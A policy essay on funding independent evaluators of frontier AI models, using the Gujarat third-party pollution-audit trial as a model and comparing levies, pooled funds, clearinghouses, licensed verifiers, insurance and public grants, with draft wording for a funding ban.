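Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to get outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that were sensible on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row,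 and a firm caught cheating could lose its certificate. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They left about half of 473 plants under the old rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

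The colleges also checked some plants under the old system and found 59% of them over the legal limit for one air pollutant, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

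Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

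The team introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A fixed fee alone would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work, and a plant could still bribe its auditor if nobody checked the readings.

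In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, with plants paying a fixed fee. But the regulator still hadn't adopted the trial's repeat visits by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The statewide scheme may therefore achieve less than the trial did. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie, which helped fund the trial, suggests that a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors may explain why the visits weren't adopted. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the new system but didn't adopt it.

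### What carries over to AI

The easiest part of the trial to copy is letting labs pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A flat fee that covers thorough testing would also remove one reason for evaluators to stop early. The trial didn't test a levy, though, because the researchers had raised the money in the central pool for the study.

Random assignment would be harder for an AI regulator, which would have far fewer evaluators to choose from than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the trial's first year. If only two evaluators can test for biological risks, a lab knows it will get one of them and can try to stay on good terms with both. Evaluators also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for financial auditors, who similarly need time to learn a client's books. An AI regulator could assign a team to a lab for two years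 and bar the team from selling anything else to labs during that time.

Repeat checks are harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. An engineering college could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI team can do something similar if it gets the same version of the model, but a higher score might mean that the first team gave up early or that the second team was more skilled. Paying the first team a bonus for agreeing with the second would be risky, because two teams that both stopped early would also agree. It would be better for the second team to repeat perhaps 20% of the tasks with a larger budget and look for dangerous abilities that the first team missed.

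Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could punish the plants. An AI regulator without that power might get more accurate evaluations but not safer models.

The proposals for AI copy different parts of the Gujarat system.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The lab | The lab | The lab |
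| Compulsory levy | Labs, by law | The regulator or a separate administrator | The legislature |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Labs, by choice | The fund | The labs |
| Opt-in clearinghouse | Labs that join | The clearinghouse | Labs that leave, and Congress |
| Licensed verifiers | The lab | The lab, from an approved list | The lab |
| Mandatory insurance | The lab, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, or the lab by changing insurers |
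| Public grants | Taxpayers | A government agency | The government |

### A levy on labs

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for a levy. A law would make AI companies pay into a fund in advance, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. Evaluators would bid with a testing plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick the replacement. Evaluators would not earn more for passing a model or for finding more failures.

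The plan also reserves money for repeat tests, which neither the labs nor the original evaluator could block. These tests are the closest equivalent to the repeat visits in Gujarat, and funding them in advance would make them harder to drop quietly.

Each half of this plan has precedents. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's review of their products. American public companies pay for the board that oversees auditors, although they still hire their own auditors. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and sometimes appoints the reviewer itself.

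Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first. An AI regulator that had to bargain with five labs over its next budget might hesitate to send them its most demanding evaluators. A permanent formula in the law would reduce this pressure, though labs could still lobby to change it. A levy on so few companies would also need large reserves, because it could lose a large share of its income if one lab failed or merged with another.

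Britain's gambling levy already funds research in a similar way. Gambling companies pay the levy, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funding body, runs the competitions for research grants. The levy raised just under £120 million in 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary debates. A fifth of the money goes to research through UKRI, which puts the research programme's average budget at £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030.

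Under an AI levy, evaluators would depend on the administrator for work. An administrator under political pressure might avoid evaluators likely to embarrass a favoured lab. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee whose members serve fixed terms oversee the assignments under published rules, which should help. They work in AI evaluation themselves, so organisations like theirs could benefit from a guaranteed fund.

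### A fund that labs set up themselves

AI companies could also create a fund without waiting for a law. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

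Labs could easily afford this charge. Salaries for the 60 embedded evaluators in the earlier example would cost about $29 million a year, less than the largest single contribution. Basing the charge on total computing spending would be fairer than basing it on capital spending, because a lab that rents its computing may have little capital spending.

The main objection is that the fund would depend on the labs' continued support. They could cut their contributions after a year of critical reports without objecting to any particular report. Evaluators would have less reason to please any one lab, but more reason to avoid upsetting the industry as a whole.

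AI companies could make evaluators partly independent by paying irrevocably into an evaluation fund, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for six years of the board's work, and it can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust, and evaluators funded this way might become more cautious as each renewal approached.

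If an evaluator has several sources of money, losing one could do less damage. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Kalkar and colleagues note that separate committees oversee and review its research independently of both sponsors. Either sponsor could still hurt the institute by leaving, but a result that carmakers disliked wouldn't necessarily threaten the government's contribution.

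### Clearinghouses and licensed verifiers

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an opt-in fee from industry, and assign auditors to audits. Assignment is the most valuable part because it stops labs from choosing a lenient auditor.

The opt-in fee is the weak part because a lab that expected a bad audit could stay out, and a member could leave after getting one. A regulator could treat a lab's absence as a warning sign, but a law that required an audit and counted only those assigned by the clearinghouse would be more effective. Labs would then have to pay the fee in practice, even if it remained formally voluntary.

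The Federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it expects more partisan influence over them. It therefore wants the government to oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work itself. But officials who accredit and assign auditors can still decide who gets work. Curi found that some White House officials were hostile to METR, so a clearinghouse could come under pressure to leave METR off its list for reasons unrelated to METR's skill or finances.

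Other proposals would license evaluators and let the lab choose among them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a model in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether companies meet them. California passed a law of this kind, SB 813, in September 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the state will certify verifiers by 2028, but the law doesn't require labs to use them.

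A licence can keep out evaluators that lack skill or own shares in a lab, but it doesn't stop the lab from hiring the most lenient licensed evaluator. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies that competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient evaluators, but Weil points out that this would require technical expertise, and the government uses private evaluators because it lacks that expertise.

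This objection is a little too strong, because checking a sample of evaluations takes fewer experts than doing every evaluation. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only one reading in five. It may be harder to get a regulator to keep paying for the checks.

Independent payment also can't make up for an audit that covers the wrong questions. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

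### Mandatory insurance

Weil would require labs to carry liability insurance and have the insurers check the labs' safety. An insurer could hire its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and would have to pay claims if whoever it hired missed a danger. Fire insurers set a precedent in 1894 when they backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products. They needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires.

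Unlike the other proposals, this one gives the insurer that hires the evaluator a financial reason to want an accurate answer. The insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses customers to cheaper rivals if it overestimates it.

Insurers only have a financial incentive to prevent losses that they would have to pay for. Suppose a policy pays up to $300 million, and a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $300,000. The insurer would lose money by paying $1 million for an evaluation to find that risk, even though the evaluation would be worth much more than that to everyone else.

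Weil accepts that insurance won't price extreme catastrophes properly. He would keep public oversight of these risks and make insurers disclose their risk assessments. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce the catastrophic risks too. This is plausible for hacking, where small incidents are common, but less convincing for biological weapons, where an insurer might see no claims before a disaster.

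Insurers are also wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Generative AI fails three of the nine tests in a standard framework for judging whether a risk is insurable. The possible losses are too large, insurers have too little data on how often they happen, and they can't see how their customers use and control AI. A fault in one widely used model could also lead to thousands of claims at once. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million.

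One remedy CSIS suggests is licensing independent verifiers so that insurers can find out what they are covering. Insurers would then need reliable evaluations before they could do much to pay for those evaluations. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that insurers can charge more when the evidence is poor. Higher prices for poor evidence would reward labs for being easier to evaluate, but they don't remove the limit on what insurers can pay.

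Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making labs share liability for each other's catastrophes. More money would then be available to pay claims, and every lab would have a reason to want its rivals tested rigorously. After an accident, however, all the labs would benefit if the evidence against the responsible lab looked weak. LawAI published a related argument, by an author who works for an AI insurance company, that an insurer covering several labs might pay for safety work that no single lab would fund. A fire insurer covering a whole neighbourhood similarly benefits when one fireproof house protects the others.

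### Public grants and public computing

Taxpayers could pay evaluators without involving AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office can. That would help with a major shortage of staff, although the centre would depend on the Commerce Department for its work.

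Public money can also come with secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the White House won't disclose which companies its framework for testing frontier models covers, what criteria it uses or who the government's trusted partners are. Outsiders then can't tell whether officials chose an evaluator for its skill or its politics. A government may also want to protect a lab that supplies its army, or punish one that has criticised it. Multi-year grants with published criteria, awarded by an outside panel, would make it harder to do either.

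Evaluators need computing as well as salaries. OpenAI, for example, supported METR's Hugging Face investigation with $400,000 in credits. A public supercomputer can run models that anyone can download, but most of the strongest models run only on computers that a lab controls or rents, so the government would have to buy tokens from the lab to test them. If each of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members used as many tokens for general research as the hypothetical evaluator described earlier, worth $1.44 million a year, the total would be about $17 million a year at list price.

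A public body could hand out this computing as vouchers, and the law could make labs accept them from any accredited evaluator. Labs would get paid but couldn't choose who received the vouchers. Alternatively, labs could pay part of a levy in tokens, which would save public money.

Vouchers wouldn't get evaluators access to unreleased models or confidential records, which the law would have to require separately.

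### Wording the ban

A broad ban covers indirect funding, so a carelessly drafted one would disqualify every evaluator paid from a levy on AI companies. Even a narrow ban could also disqualify evaluators if "money from the lab" included money the lab had paid to the regulator.

Britain's gambling research programme avoids this dependence by paying for grants with a levy on gambling companies while restricting direct funding from them. UKRI doesn't allow companies subject to the levy to co-fund the projects, and it doesn't expect researchers to hold money directly from those companies at the same time as a grant.

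An AI ban could include an exception along these lines:

> Money or computing that came from a frontier lab is not a tie if:
>
> (a) the law fixed the lab's contribution, or the lab had irrevocably given it up;
>
> (b) a body in which no lab has a vote chose the recipient; and
>
> (c) no lab can reduce, delay or withdraw the recipient's support because of its findings.

Money from a compulsory levy would pass all three tests. Money from a voluntary fund would pass only if the labs could no longer take it back. A licensed verifier hired by the lab would fail test (b). Tokens that a lab donated to a public computing programme would pass if the donation was final and the programme chose the users.

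A funding ban needs a separate exception for evaluations commissioned by insurers. The insurer chooses the evaluator, but the lab negotiates the premium and can switch insurers if it dislikes the result. The regulator could accept these evaluations when the insurer would bear a large share of the losses in question, but not as evidence about catastrophes whose losses would far exceed the policy limit.

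The exception for levy grants shouldn't cover an evaluator's other ties to AI companies. If an evaluator receives a levy grant and also has a consulting contract with a lab, the contract should still count as company funding.

The law also has to address whether researchers who received industry money before the levy can receive levy funding. Some academics wanted the gambling programme to exclude researchers funded within at least the previous three years by GambleAware, a charity that had relied on voluntary industry donations. The anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy called a five-year delay good practice in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*. The government instead let organisations that GambleAware had funded apply if they met the other conditions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*.

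The government's approach suits AI better. A three-year wait would exclude many of the evaluators that a levy is supposed to free from lab money, including METR if the tokens it gets from labs counted as funding. Evaluators could instead give up the labs' support when they receive their first levy payment.

### A ban used alone

If Gujarat had banned auditors from taking the plants' money and done nothing else, hardly anyone would have done the audits. A similar ban would have a less extreme effect on AI evaluators because they have other sources of income, but many would rely more on a few donors, some of whom own shares in AI labs.

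The trial suggests that a strict ban may be less necessary once someone other than the companies being evaluated assigns, pays and checks the evaluators. In the trial's second year, 15 of the 27 audit firms that worked under the new system also took jobs directly from other plants under the old one. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports under both systems, the effect of the new system was about as large on most measures as it was overall. A ban on any tie to the industry, like the middle ban, would have excluded those 15 firms, although they reported more honestly under the new system.

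The equivalent for AI would be to let an evaluator with a Google DeepMind contract take a levy-funded assignment at Anthropic, subject to repeat checks. The comparison is imperfect because Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of possible clients and could lose one without much harm, whereas an evaluator with five might worry about its reputation with all of them.

If a levy paid for evaluations but there were no funding ban, a lab could still reward a lenient evaluator with a consulting contract or a grant. The narrow ban would prevent most of these rewards if it also covered payments for a year or so after the evaluation.

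If a legislature passed the ban now and the levy two years later, small evaluators would have to find donors for those two years or close, and their staff would probably go to work for the labs. Starting the fund first would do little harm, because evaluators could begin replacing lab money before the ban required it.
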